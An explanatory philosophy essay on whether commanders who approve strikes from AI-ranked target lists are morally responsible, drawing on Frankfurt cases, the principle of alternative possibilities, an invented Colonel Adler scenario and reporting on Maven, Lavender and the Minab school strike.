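# Moral responsibility for strikes chosen from a machine's list: Frankfurt cases and reasons-responsiveness

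## What a strike list does and what it means to own a choice

Armed forces use software to find possible targets and rank them by priority, and a commander who approves a strike may see only the top few. If the strike was wrong, people will ask whether she is to blame, and she may reply that she could only choose from what was on the screen. Whether that reply excuses her depends on whether she is morally responsible for the strike, meaning that she is related to it in a way that makes it fair to praise or blame her for it. Since 1969, philosophers have argued over whether someone who had no alternative can still be responsible for what she did, and much of that argument applies to the commander.

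### From sensor data to an approval

A decision-support system is software that finds, filters, ranks or proposes options while a human authorizes the decision. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) distinguish three kinds of output. The software can describe (flag the relevant items in a mass of data), predict (forecast enemy troop movements) or prescribe (nominate targets or recommend a course of action). A single system may do some or all of these.

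*AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo on US forces by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes a hypothetical use. Analysts ask for targets in an area. The software combines intercepted enemy communications, satellite images of concealed vehicles and social media posts from people living nearby, and returns a ranked list. Each entry includes a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the harm a strike would do to civilians and their surroundings. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to hit it, and the software pairs available aircraft or other platforms with suitable munitions. New intelligence then shows that the target is about to move, so the analyst asks for options that use only the forces already in position. The munition on hand has a larger blast radius, and the software updates its harm estimate. The authorizing commander, advised by a military lawyer, must weigh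 the added danger to civilians against the chance that the target escapes.

Before the commander sees the list, several choices have already been made: which data to use, how to score the candidates, how many to show, and whether to leave out every weapon that cannot arrive in time. Rosen and Anderson-Samways conclude that such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". Blanchard and Bruun make the milder claim that software for prioritizing targets influences which targets its user sees. The memo's example is only an illustration and gives no figures on how often a commander would have chosen differently from a fuller list, but it shows how her options could be limited without anyone intending it.

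An autonomous weapon, by contrast, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. It does this by matching sensor data against target profiles that people set beforehand. If it misclassifies a civilian as a combatant, it attacks the civilian unless something stops it, whereas the same error in a decision-support system harms nobody until a person accepts it and acts on it. The distinction can be hard to draw in practice. Blanchard and Bruun cite the US Patriot missile system, which leaves the decision to engage to its operator in manual mode and engages on its own in "auto-fire" mode.

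The Pentagon's main directive on autonomy in weapons nevertheless follows that line, covering autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not decision support, even though Rosen and Anderson-Samways report that decision-support systems are already in operational use. They think the omission rests on the mistaken presumption that software leaves human judgment intact if it shapes a decision without executing it. The familiar worry about autonomous weapons is that nobody made the particular decision to strike, whereas with decision support somebody plainly did, and the doubt is about how far the decision was her own.

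### Alternatives and reasons

"I had no choice" is a common excuse. It appeals to the principle of alternative possibilities (PAP), which holds that a person is morally responsible for what she did only if she could have done otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) gives the example of Kurt, who steals John's lunch in a cafeteria. Most people would blame Kurt, but most would stop if they learned that a bully had coerced him or that a neurological disorder had compelled him.

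PAP states only a necessary condition for responsibility, so a commander with a dozen options satisfies it but may still have some other excuse. "Could" also means more than logical possibility. It is logically possible for a skydiver to float in midair after jumping, but she has no power to do it, and a commander has no more power to pick a site she has never heard of. A man who hands his wallet to a mugger is a harder case. He could have refused in the sense that he controlled his own arm, but any reasonable person in his place would feel that there was no other option. According to the encyclopedia's entry, it is unclear which sense of "could" PAP requires.

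Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, attacked the principle with what philosophers now call a Frankfurt case. In such a case, something ensures that a person acts in a certain way but plays no part in why she does, because she acts that way for her own reasons. She could not have done otherwise, yet in Frankfurt's view she is just as responsible as she would have been if she could have.

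If responsibility doesn't require alternatives, one answer to what it does require is reasons-responsiveness. On this view, a person is responsible for an act when the process that led to it was suitably sensitive to reasons, including reasons for acting differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* calls John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's version the most influential. Their version considers the process actually at work in the person, not whether other courses were open to her.

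So a defender of PAP will ask what else the commander could have approved, and a follower of Frankfurt will ask why she approved what she did.

### What "responsible" can mean

Moral responsibility differs from causal responsibility. Someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion she had no reason to expect has caused the explosion but may not be to blame for it. So the fact that a commander's approval led to deaths doesn't settle whether the commander is morally responsible for them.

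Moral responsibility has more than one sense. Gary Watson separated attributability from accountability in 1996, and Shoemaker argued in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) that a full theory also needs answerability. An act is attributable to an agent when it expresses her values and commitments. She is answerable for it when she must explain and justify it. She is accountable for it when others may blame or praise her for it.

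Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, illustrates three senses of responsibility with Herbert, an executive who interviews job applicants, ranks them and makes the final choice. He rejects April, who complains that he did so because of her ethnicity, and a panel finds him "responsible". The panel might mean that the rejection reveals Herbert as a person who discriminates, that he owes an explanation, or that he deserves blame. Kozlovski then changes the case so that Herbert relies on an accredited but opaque hiring system, which recommends the rejection because of a bias he had no reason to suspect. Kozlovski concludes that Herbert is then not directly responsible in any of the three senses. The decision did not come from any prejudice of his, he cannot explain the system's recommendation, and he did not know that he was discriminating.

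In that example the three senses fail together, but one can fail without the others. A manager may take the blame for a decision that an employee made. The user of an opaque system may be unable to justify its output and still deserve blame for relying on it carelessly. Both examples come from *Owning Decisions* (Zeiser 2024), which is mainly about attributability. Software that recommends an action has a built-in way of weighing aims, drawbacks and side-effects. Zeiser argues that when a user follows the recommendation without having understood and endorsed that weighing, the decision is less the user's own. The problem is smaller with software that only supplies information, but it remains, since someone had to decide what to measure and how. Zeiser suggests that attributability may come in degrees, which seems right for a commander who understands much of her software but not all of it.

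Smith (2012), in a reply to Shoemaker also called *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, rejects the three-way division and defends a unified account. Zeiser describes Smith's position as the view that answerability is the only real kind of responsibility. A judge can leave this dispute open, because even if responsibility is a single notion, "whose decision was it?" and "who is to blame?" are different questions, and they have different answers in the manager's case.

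A commander owns a choice, in the sense used here, when it is attributable to her and she is accountable for it. (Zeiser's phrase "decision ownership" covers only attributability.) The definition leaves out answerability because an officer owes her superiors an explanation of every strike she signs, including one she signed without reading. We therefore can't tell whether a choice was hers from the fact that she owes an explanation for it.

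She must also have known enough. Philosophers treat this knowledge condition as separate from control, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) lists four things that an agent might have to be aware of: what she is doing, its moral significance, its consequences, and the alternatives to it. Philosophers dispute the last of these, and their dispute matters in practice when someone chooses from a shortened list. Neil Levy holds that people deserve blame only if they believed that alternatives were available and understood what was at stake in them. Carolina Sartorio holds instead that a person can be blameworthy even while knowing that she could not have done otherwise, as long as that knowledge does not interfere with her deliberation.

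Ignorance does not always excuse people either. In the encyclopedia's example, John presses what he thinks is a light switch and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. If John failed to read a conspicuous warning above the button, his ignorance may be his own fault, and most philosophers think that blameworthy ignorance does not excuse a person, at least not completely.

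### Colonel Adler's list

In an invented case, Colonel Adler must stop an ammunition supply before dawn. Her decision-support system holds 12 candidate targets that all appear lawful. It shows her three, each with a military value out of 10 and an expected number of civilian deaths. She has four minutes to approve one or decline all. The system does not show her candidate D, which it ranked fourth because the aircraft for that strike needs 15 more minutes. Adler approves B.

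| Candidate | Military value | Expected civilian deaths | On Adler's screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 | Yes |
| B | 8 | 3 | Yes |
| C | 7 | 4 | Yes |
| D | 8 | 0 | No (15 more minutes) |

B has the same military value as A with half the expected deaths, and it is better than C on both measures. Once Adler has decided to strike something on the screen, these figures make B the clear choice. The harder choice is between B and D, since D would spare three lives but take a quarter of an hour longer. Adler never got to make that comparison because the ranking had already settled it. The ranking even put A above D, as if the delay were worse than six expected deaths, and this is the sort of built-in weighing that worries Zeiser. Adler still has one hard decision to make, which is whether stopping the ammunition is worth the three deaths expected at B.

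The case comes in four versions.

1. Shown all 12 candidates, Adler would still have chosen B, because she would have thought the delay for D too long.
2. Shown D, she would have chosen it.
3. The screen omits the civilian estimates.
4. Had she declined, a second officer would have approved B within a minute.

Versions 1 and 2 have the same three candidates, the same four minutes and the same approval. They differ only in what Adler would have done with a longer list. In version 1, the absence of D made no difference to her choice, so the case is close to Frankfurt's examples. In version 2, it led her to choose B instead of D, and so led to three expected deaths. Someone who considers only which options Adler had must judge the two versions alike, because D was unavailable in both.

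Version 3 concerns what Adler knows. Without the estimates, A and B both appear as an 8, and if she picks the one with fewer deaths, it is by luck. She still knows that she is authorizing an attack, and an officer of her rank will presumably assume that civilians may die in it. But she doesn't know how many, so she lacks her best reason for preferring B to A. How far this excuses her depends partly on whether she ought to have noticed the missing figures and asked for them, with four minutes to decide.

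Like Black in Frankfurt's example, the second officer in version 4 stands ready to intervene. Black would make Jones himself do a certain thing if Jones did not decide to do it on his own, but the second officer would leave Adler alone and approve the strike in her place. (Frankfurt adds that a machine programmed to do what Black does would serve as well.) Adler can therefore avoid approving the strike on B, but she cannot prevent it by declining. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes responsibility for an action from responsibility for its consequences, and in version 4 the two may call for different verdicts, because the approval was up to her, while the attack would have gone ahead a minute later without her.

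## Finding out which options were closed, and how

Nine of the 12 candidates in Adler's system never appeared on her screen, and the screen doesn't show why. Perhaps no aircraft could reach them in time, or perhaps the display only had room for three. To work out what she could have chosen, someone has to check the software to find where each missing candidate was excluded.

### From detection to the approval screen

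A possible target passes through roughly six stages before reaching a commander. Real systems may reorder or repeat some of them, but a judge can use the six as a checklist.

| Stage | What can drop out | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | An object that no sensor covered or that the software failed to pick out | Raw imagery or intercepts that an analyst can re-examine |
| Classification threshold | An object that scored just below the confidence needed to count as a target | Its score, and the threshold in force that day |
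| Filter by weapons and time | A target that no available force could hit by the deadline | The filter settings, and the position and weapons of each unit |
| Ranking | Nothing yet, but a target can sink to where nobody will look | The full ranked list and the weight of each factor |
| Display cut-off | Everything below the last line shown | A copy of the screen, next to the full list |
| Approval screen | Facts about a target, or a workable way to decline | The screen layout, and a log of clicks and times |

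Losses at detection are the hardest to trace, because the software has no entry for an object it never registered. According to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, the Maven Smart System, the main US targeting software, identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven's rate fell below 30%. These figures give only a rough idea of how many objects the software misses, because they are old and don't separate missed objects from mislabelled ones.

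A low score can hide a candidate even when the sensors work. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes a training exercise in which software watched a hotel's surveillance feeds for a role-player from the opposing team. The role-player left by a side exit, head lowered and lightly disguised, and the software ranked that feed below others with more confident matches. Because the footage survived, an analyst was able to rewind it after another sensor suggested that the role-player had left, and recognized an uneven walk.

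The weapons filter can mix physical limits with policy. According to The Decoder, Maven recommends weapons partly by how many are in stock. A system that filtered targets on that basis might leave out a target that only a scarce missile could hit, even if the missile was ready to fire.

People also close options. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) gives an account of the US targeting process from Shashank Joshi of The Economist. A commander asks for options. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of buildings such as schools, and a specialist called a weaponeer matches targets to munitions. A lawyer then advises the commander on the consequences of different strikes, planners turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff issue the orders. A site may be missing from the commander's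 screen because somebody rightly put it on a no-strike list, and only the staff's records would show that.

### Removed, hidden and costly options

An option was removed if nobody could have carried it out in time, whatever the screen had shown. It was hidden if forces could have carried it out but it did not appear on the commander's screen. It was harder to reach if she could have got to it only by taking an extra step, such as querying for a longer list, waiting or calling her staff.

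An option can be hidden and also take effort to reach, as when the officer would have had to run a query to see it. We then need to know whether she had time to run the query and any reason to do so. An officer who thinks the list is complete has little reason to press a button for more results.

It is easy to call an option removed too quickly, because a deadline may be only a setting. Suppose the software drops every target that takes more than ten minutes to reach. If the enemy convoy will be gone in ten minutes, the slower targets really were removed. If the operation could have waited an hour, they were executable and the setting hid them. The log might read the same in both cases, so a judge has to ask where the ten minutes came from. (Whether any of these closures excuses the commander is a further question.)

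### Declining to strike

Declining to strike needs its own entry, because it usually remains an option after every filter has been applied. A commander whose software offers a single target can still strike it or decline. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, explains that in UK targeting doctrine a legal adviser answers whether forces could lawfully strike a target, while a policy adviser answers whether they should. Even if every target on a list is lawful and feasible, the policy adviser may be right to conclude that forces should strike none of them.

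On paper, the commander can nearly always decline a strike. Talbert worries that non-strike options may be present "only nominally", because time pressure has turned approval into a formality. The screen's design can add to the pressure. Talbert writes that approval becomes the default if it takes five clicks to question a target and one to approve it.

Declining a strike is a real option for a commander only if her refusal would stop it and she has enough time and information to decide to refuse. It also matters how her superiors treat officers who refuse. Good evidence would be how often commanders in the same position had refused before and what happened to them afterwards. A low refusal rate wouldn't prove that the option wasn't real, though, since careful staff may already have removed the bad targets.

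### Maven in the Iran war

The United States and Israel began their air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026, and US officials have openly discussed Maven's part in it. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. He says Maven merges data from many sources into one picture, identifies the unit best placed to hit a target, and generates courses of action, including the route of attack and the munitions. Klare adds that commanders can have Maven list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. A commander who picks the type sets one of the list's filters herself.

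The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post report, says that during the planning for Iran, Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. It also quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, as saying that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Both can be true, because a person can make the final decision from a list that software has already narrowed.

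Accounts differ on the role of Claude, the Anthropic language model that the Pentagon had connected to Maven. Defense One describes it as an interface that helps Maven's other parts work together and does not itself recommend targets, whereas Klare says the combined system generates and ranks target lists. The difference matters for judging Anthropic's part, but a commander had the same options whichever component ranked the targets.

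O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, which works out to about one every four minutes. The time per review can't be calculated from this rate, because many officers work in parallel and the military had prepared many of the targets before the war. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators' windows for review were "exceedingly small", but gave no number.

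Reports also differ on how many targets the software proposed. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* gives roughly 1,000 for the first day, while the Washington Post reported hundreds. If the Post is right, some of that day's targets must have come from elsewhere. None of these figures shows how many proposals commanders rejected, which would be better evidence of whether declining was a real option.

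### Lavender and Gospel

The evidence on Israel's systems is weaker. Gospel reportedly recommends buildings to attack, and Lavender marks people as suspected militants. The best-known account of Lavender, published by the magazine +972 in April 2024, relied on anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians and that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

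If the officers' account is accurate, there was almost no real option to decline, since 20 seconds is not enough to examine the evidence about anyone. Talbert treats the reporting as contested and says that his argument doesn't depend on it. Responsible Statecraft reports as fact that Lavender had a 10% false-positive rate, meaning that about one in ten of the people it marked was not a militant. Such a rate would be grave for the people wrongly marked, but it doesn't show which options the list left out.

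### The school at Minab

On the first day of the Iran war, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the attack to the United States and counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts are higher. A preliminary US inquiry also found American forces responsible, but O'Connor reports that the Pentagon had not released the findings as of 26 November. Most of what is known about the cause therefore comes from unnamed officials.

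They largely agree on how the error began. The school building had once belonged to an Iranian naval base, but walls had separated it from the base for about a decade. The Decoder, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst noticed the change in 2019 and flagged it in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. Reviewers later looked at the building several times, but nobody updated the database.

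Officials disagree more about AI. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, March 2026), former officers and others familiar with the campaign said that people had built the target list over decades, and that human reviewers would have looked at the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Reviewers who noticed an anomaly could have asked for software to compare old and new satellite images, but it is unclear whether anyone did. Officials likewise told the New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause.

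By the autumn, people involved in the internal review were giving Bloomberg a different emphasis. They said, according to EconoTimes's summary, that Maven had included the wrongly labelled site in its first-day recommendations and that some Central Command staff had trusted those recommendations too much. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) lists outdated intelligence, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI among the failures officials described.

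These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. People failed to correct the record, and the software may then have recommended a target from it. How much that recommendation contributed to the attack is still disputed. Nobody in these accounts alleges that the software ordered it.

It matters to a judge that the commanders at Minab could have left the school alone, but the decisive reason to do so was missing from the target list and held in a separate tool. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* cites CNN sources who said that senior commanders, for "expediency", bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date. If that is right, the commanders had been warned that their information was unreliable, even though they didn't know about the school. They could have had the target checked again, but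 chose not to spend the time and effort.

### Alternatives that never appear

Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, argues that military thinking conflates two ways software can mislead a commander. In automation bias, the commander sees several plausible targets but picks the wrong one because she gives too much weight to the software's recommendation. In what Talbert calls the triage trap, the software filters out the other targets and shows the commander one "best" target, which she can only approve or reject. Adler would have shown automation bias if she had chosen A over B because A was at the top of the screen. Her failure to consider D is an example of the triage trap.

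The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Training can make a commander more sceptical of a recommendation, but she cannot discover that D exists through scepticism alone. Talbert therefore wants military doctrine to specify when a system must show competing hypotheses, alternative targets or its own uncertainty, even if this takes longer. Some of the article's other proposals, such as hiding the software's confidence score until an analyst has recorded a first judgment, mainly help people assess what the system has already shown them.

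Talbert offers little evidence of how often the trap occurs. In the article's clearest historical case, Patriot missile crews in 2003 trusted automated classifications over contrary human observations and helped to shoot down two friendly aircraft. Talbert acknowledges that this is a case of automation bias. Experiments on how readily people defer to software also concern automation bias. The article therefore gives a judge good reason to check whether options were missing, but not to assume that they were.

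One reply is that commanders have never seen every option, because long before Maven their staffs discarded most of the possibilities and briefed the few they thought best. Software might even lengthen the list. The US Air Force tested this in 2025 in an exercise called DASH 2, in which software and human teams proposed courses of action for battle problems. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the software answered in under ten seconds, produced 30 times as many options as the human-only teams and was about as accurate. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that some of the plans would not have worked and quoted a general who said people would still have to check them.

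The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that in a later trial, DASH 3, 97% of the best software's options were viable, and the software took less than a minute. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options were viable. Comparing the best software with typical human performance favors the software, and Breaking Defense (2026) contrasts the trial with other recent Air Force tests in which planning algorithms made subtle errors. Even so, these trials make it hard to maintain that software must leave a commander with fewer good options than her staff would have found.

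But a commander may not see every option that is generated. In DASH 2, two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems, or about 300 per problem. No commander can read 300 plans in four minutes, so someone has to rank them and cut the list. The cut-off matters more than it did when the staff had three ideas.

The reply does give the judge a baseline, which is what Adler's staff would have found by hand. If they would have found only one target before dawn, a list of three widened her choice, even though it left out D. The reply also gives the judge reason to ask how easily Adler could have recovered the discarded options. She can ask a staff officer what else he considered and why he dropped it. With software, she can do the same only if someone has built it to keep the full list and given her a way to open it.

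### What was closed to Adler

The system ranked D fourth, so D had passed the filter by weapons and time and was dropped at the display cut-off. If waiting 15 more minutes would still have left time before dawn, D was executable and therefore hidden in versions 1 and 2. If dawn would have come first, D was removed, and a longer screen would only have shown Adler a target she couldn't use. The case gives her no way to call up the rest of the list. If she had a button for this and some reason to press it, D would also have been costly, because calling it up would have used part of her four minutes. The eight candidates ranked below D were hidden too, if forces could have hit them in time.

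In version 3, no more targets are removed from her options, but the civilian estimates are hidden from her, much as the analyst's note was hidden at Minab. If she could have got the figures in time by calling her staff, they were available to her, but only with extra effort.

She could decline in every version. In versions 1 and 2 this looks like a real option, because four minutes is enough to read three rows of figures and decide that stopping the ammunition isn't worth three deaths. It would look less real if her superiors had punished the last officer who declined. In version 3 she has less information, although the missing estimates are themselves a reason to hold off. In version 4, declining would not by itself stop the strike. Preventing it was impossible if the second officer would approve B whatever she did, and only difficult if she could have talked him out of it or appealed to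 a superior within the minute.

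## Deciding whether having no alternative is an excuse

Suppose we know from the logs that Adler could not have chosen any target missing from her screen. She argues that nobody can fairly blame her for her choice because the alternatives were unavailable. Her argument relies on PAP, which almost nobody doubted when Frankfurt attacked it in 1969. Even philosophers who disagreed sharply about free will accepted it, and some called it an a priori truth, one that needs no support from experience.

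### Why the excuse seems sound

Much of the support for PAP comes from excuses that nearly everyone accepts, like Kurt's when a disorder compels him to steal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the principle adds people with severe kleptomania or agoraphobia, and criminals whose acts resulted from a brain tumour. Compulsion also reduces praise, so a man who cannot stop himself giving things away gets less credit for generosity. PAP explains all of these judgments by the fact that none of these people could have done otherwise.

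People who have no alternative have usually lost something else as well. A severe compulsion may also stop a person from weighing reasons as other people do, and perhaps that is what excuses him. Ordinary cases are poor evidence for either explanation because the two losses so often occur together. To test the explanations separately, we need somebody who deliberates normally but has no alternative, which is the kind of person Frankfurt set out to describe.

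PAP's defenders take earlier choices into account. In the encyclopedia's example, Tom becomes violent when drunk and cannot help punching someone, but he is still to blame because he could have chosen not to drink. Similarly, a commander who told her staff last week to cut every list to three targets can't excuse her choice just by saying that tonight's list was short.

Computer scientists still build PAP into formal definitions of responsibility. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) treats a decision procedure as a tree of choices. An agent is responsible for an outcome if, at some point on the path actually taken, that agent had a strategy that would have prevented it. The paper calls PAP "Frankfurt's principle", although Frankfurt stated it to refute it. By this definition, Adler is responsible for the attack on B in versions 1 to 3, because she could have stopped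 it by declining, but not in version 4 if the second officer would have approved B whatever she did.

### Fairness and "ought implies can"

The simplest argument for PAP is that it's unfair to blame people for what they could not avoid. This is especially persuasive when blame brings punishment, but it may assume what it is supposed to prove. The encyclopedia's entry points out that anyone who doubts that responsibility requires alternatives will also doubt that fair blame requires them. Hieronymi (2020), in *Fairness, Sanction, and Condemnation*, observes that writers often say a fair sanction requires an adequate opportunity to avoid it, but rarely ask why. One plausible reason is that people need to be able to plan their lives so that they avoid penalties. That is a good reason not to demote an officer for something she could not help, but it is less clearly a reason not to judge that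 she acted badly.

David Widerker gave the argument more structure in 2000 by asking critics of PAP what the person should have done instead. In *The W-Defense Defended*, Capes (2024) sets out the reasoning in two premises. A person is blameworthy for an act only if it would have been reasonable to expect him not to do it, and it is not reasonable to expect someone to avoid what he could not have avoided. To support the second premise, Capes describes Sandy and George, who see a child drowning. Sandy could swim out to her, but George could not because he is recovering from open-heart surgery. We can reasonably expect Sandy, but not George, to rescue the child, apparently just because only she is able to.

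Other philosophers derive PAP from the principle that "ought" implies "can", which is often associated with Immanuel Kant and means that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Scholten (2020) sets out the derivation in *Ought implies can, asymmetrical freedom, and the practical irrelevance of transcendental freedom*. In plain words, it runs as follows.

1. If a person ought not to do something, she can refrain from doing it.
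2. An act is wrong if and only if she ought not to do it.
3. So if an act is wrong, she can refrain from doing it.
4. She is blameworthy for an act only if it was wrong.
5. So she is blameworthy for an act only if she can refrain from doing it.

On this reasoning, whether Adler has an excuse depends on the accusation. If someone says she ought to have struck D, she can reply that she had no way to select it. She has no such reply if someone says she ought not to have struck at all, because she could have declined.

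The derivation works only for blame. Someone who deserves praise has usually done what she ought to do, and "ought implies can" then implies only that she was able to do it, which we already know because she did it. Scholten tries to repair the derivation for praise and finds that it would need an obviously false premise, such as that people deserve praise only for wrong acts. Kant thought that a son who cannot help doing his duty to his sick father acts freely in the highest degree. So if the software had left Adler unable to do anything but hold fire, and she held fire because she thought the deaths would not be justified, this principle would give no reason to deny her credit.

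The fourth step can be disputed even for blame. Zimmerman (1993), in *Obligation, Responsibility and Alternate Possibilities*, argues that blame depends on what a person believed her obligations were, not on what they actually were. Suppose Adler believes a false report that B is a clinic and approves the strike anyway. B is an ammunition store and the strike is justified, but she still seems seriously blameworthy. A defender of the derivation could reply that it is wrong in itself to approve an attack on what one believes is a clinic, whatever the building turns out to be. But a judge who adopts Zimmerman's position can accept "ought implies can" and still reject PAP.

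### Three men and a threat

Frankfurt's paper begins by explaining why the principle of alternate possibilities (PAP) looks so plausible. In the cases that first come to mind, such as coercion and hypnosis, whatever makes an act unavoidable also causes it. Frankfurt sets out to separate the two with the example of Jones, who decides for his own reasons to do something. Someone then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it, and he goes ahead. Whether Jones is responsible depends on how the threat affected him, and Frankfurt considers three possibilities.

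In one case, Jones is an unreasonable man who carries out his decisions whatever the cost. The threat has no effect on him, so he is as responsible as he would have been without it. This is consistent with the principle of alternate possibilities (PAP), because Jones would have ignored the threat if he had decided on something else, so the threat never took away his alternatives.

In another version of the case, the threat terrifies Jones so much that he forgets his earlier decision and acts from fear alone. He may be responsible for the decision but is hardly responsible for the act, because the decision played no part in it.

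The threat impresses the remaining Jones without panicking him, and he would have given in to it if he had not already made up his mind. When he acts, he acts only for his original reasons. Frankfurt thinks we should judge him exactly as we would if we had never heard of the threat. He admits that in real life it would be very hard to know whether a man had acted from his own reasons, from fear, or from both. An investigator trying to establish why an officer approved a strike faces the same difficulty.

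Frankfurt thinks this last Jones probably wasn't coerced, but the argument holds either way. If he wasn't, then coercion requires not only an irresistible threat but also that the person act because of it. If he was, then a coerced person can be responsible. Either way, when a threat excuses someone, it does so because it led him to act, not merely because he had no alternative.

A defender of PAP can still object that Jones had an alternative, because he could have defied the threat and taken the penalty, just as the man facing the mugger could have kept his wallet. Frankfurt left open whether this counts as being able to do otherwise and changed the example so that the question no longer arises.

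### Black, who never has to act

In the new version, Black is ready to make Jones perform a certain act but prefers not to reveal his intention. He waits until Jones is about to decide, and he will step in only if it becomes clear that Jones will decide on something else. He would then control both the decision and the act. Black can predict Jones's decisions, perhaps because Jones's face has always twitched before one kind of choice and never before the other.

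Frankfurt lets the reader choose Black's method, which could be a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of the brain. Whatever readers take "could have done otherwise" to mean, they can pick a method that would deprive Jones of that ability. Black stands ready to use it, but Jones decides for his own reasons to do just what Black wants. Black never steps in, and everything happens "just as it would have happened without Black's presence".

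Frankfurt concludes that Jones bears exactly the responsibility he would have borne if Black had not been there. The reasoning is as follows.

1. Circumstances can make an act unavoidable without playing any part in bringing it about.
2. When they do, the person would have done the same thing, and for the same reasons, if those circumstances had been absent.
3. If a fact played no part in why someone acted, it cannot excuse her for acting.
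4. So the fact that someone could not have done otherwise does not, by itself, excuse her.

PAP implies that having no alternative is always an excuse, so if the argument is sound, PAP is false. The argument doesn't show that Jones is responsible, because he may have another excuse, such as ignorance, which Black's presence would not remove.

A follower of Widerker should reject the third step. He can agree that Black played no part in what Jones did and still insist that nobody could reasonably have expected Jones to do anything else. Capes reports that Frankfurt, replying to Widerker in 2003, accepted that a person can be blameworthy for something he could not reasonably have been expected to avoid, as long as whatever made the expectation unreasonable had nothing to do with his doing it. Michael McKenna answers Widerker's question by pointing to what Jones did. If Jones broke a promise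 for selfish reasons, knowing it was wrong, then he seems to be to blame.

Capes concedes that we feel drawn to both views, depending on which features of the story we focus on, but Frankfurt's argument is stronger. When we accept "I couldn't help it" as an excuse, we normally take it to explain what the person did. If Jones learned about Black a week later and offered him as an excuse, he would be citing something that had no effect on him at the time, and it would be odd if a stranger's unused plan could excuse him. Capes also replies that Jones kept a small alternative, because he could have avoided making the decision on his own. Other critics also deny that these cases remove every alternative.

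### Machines, cars and a hidden addiction

In a footnote, Frankfurt allows that Black's role could be played by a programmed machine, or by natural forces that involve no will or design. Fischer (1982) worked out a computerized version in *Responsibility and Control*. Black, now a neurosurgeon, has secretly put a device in Jones's brain, and a computer uses it to monitor how Jones is inclined to vote. If Jones leans towards Jimmy Carter, the computer will make him decide to vote for Ronald Reagan and then do so. Jones decides on Reagan by himself, so the computer only monitors him. Fischer thinks it plausible that Jones is responsible for his vote, but obvious that he would not have been if the computer had intervened.

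Some readers distrust verdicts about brain implants, but Fischer and Mark Ravizza offer a case without any (from their 1998 book, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Sally is having a driving lesson in a car with dual controls. She steers right, and her instructor is happy to let her. If she had shown any inclination to go another way, the instructor would have used the second set of controls to take the car right anyway. Sally steered the car, though she could not have made it go anywhere else. Fischer (1997, *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*) tells the same story with himself at the wheel and says that the driver has guidance control, a kind of control that does not require alternatives.

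The driving lesson makes Frankfurt's inference easier to accept, because nobody would say that the instructor steered the car. But it is weaker than the case of Black in one respect, because the instructor can control where the car goes but not what Sally decides. She could still have decided to turn left and tried to. A defender of PAP can therefore say that she is responsible only for her decision, since she couldn't have changed the car's direction.

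Another of Frankfurt's examples, from 1983, rules out a different decision as well as a different action, again without any gadgets. A man takes a drug because he expects to enjoy it. He doesn't know that he is addicted, and that if he had not chosen freely to take the drug, the addiction would have made him decide to take it and then do so. In fact, the addiction plays no part in what he does.

### An Adler who could not have decided otherwise

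To turn Adler's case into a strict Frankfurt case, we have to make her unable to decide on anything but B, not just remove the other options from her screen. Suppose the decision-support system can monitor and control her deliberation through an implant she doesn't know about. If she starts to lean towards A or C, or towards declining, the system will make her decide on B and approve it. If she leans towards B, it will do nothing.

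Suppose also that she thinks the ammunition is not worth three civilian deaths. She approves B anyway, because officers who clear their lists get promoted. The system detects no inclination to choose anything else and does not intervene.

On Frankfurt's reasoning, Adler is as much to blame as she would have been without the implant, because she would still have approved B at the same moment and to get the same promotion. She could not have declined, so Widerker would ask what she should have done instead. But she wasn't trying to decline, and only her ambition stopped her from acting on her better judgment.

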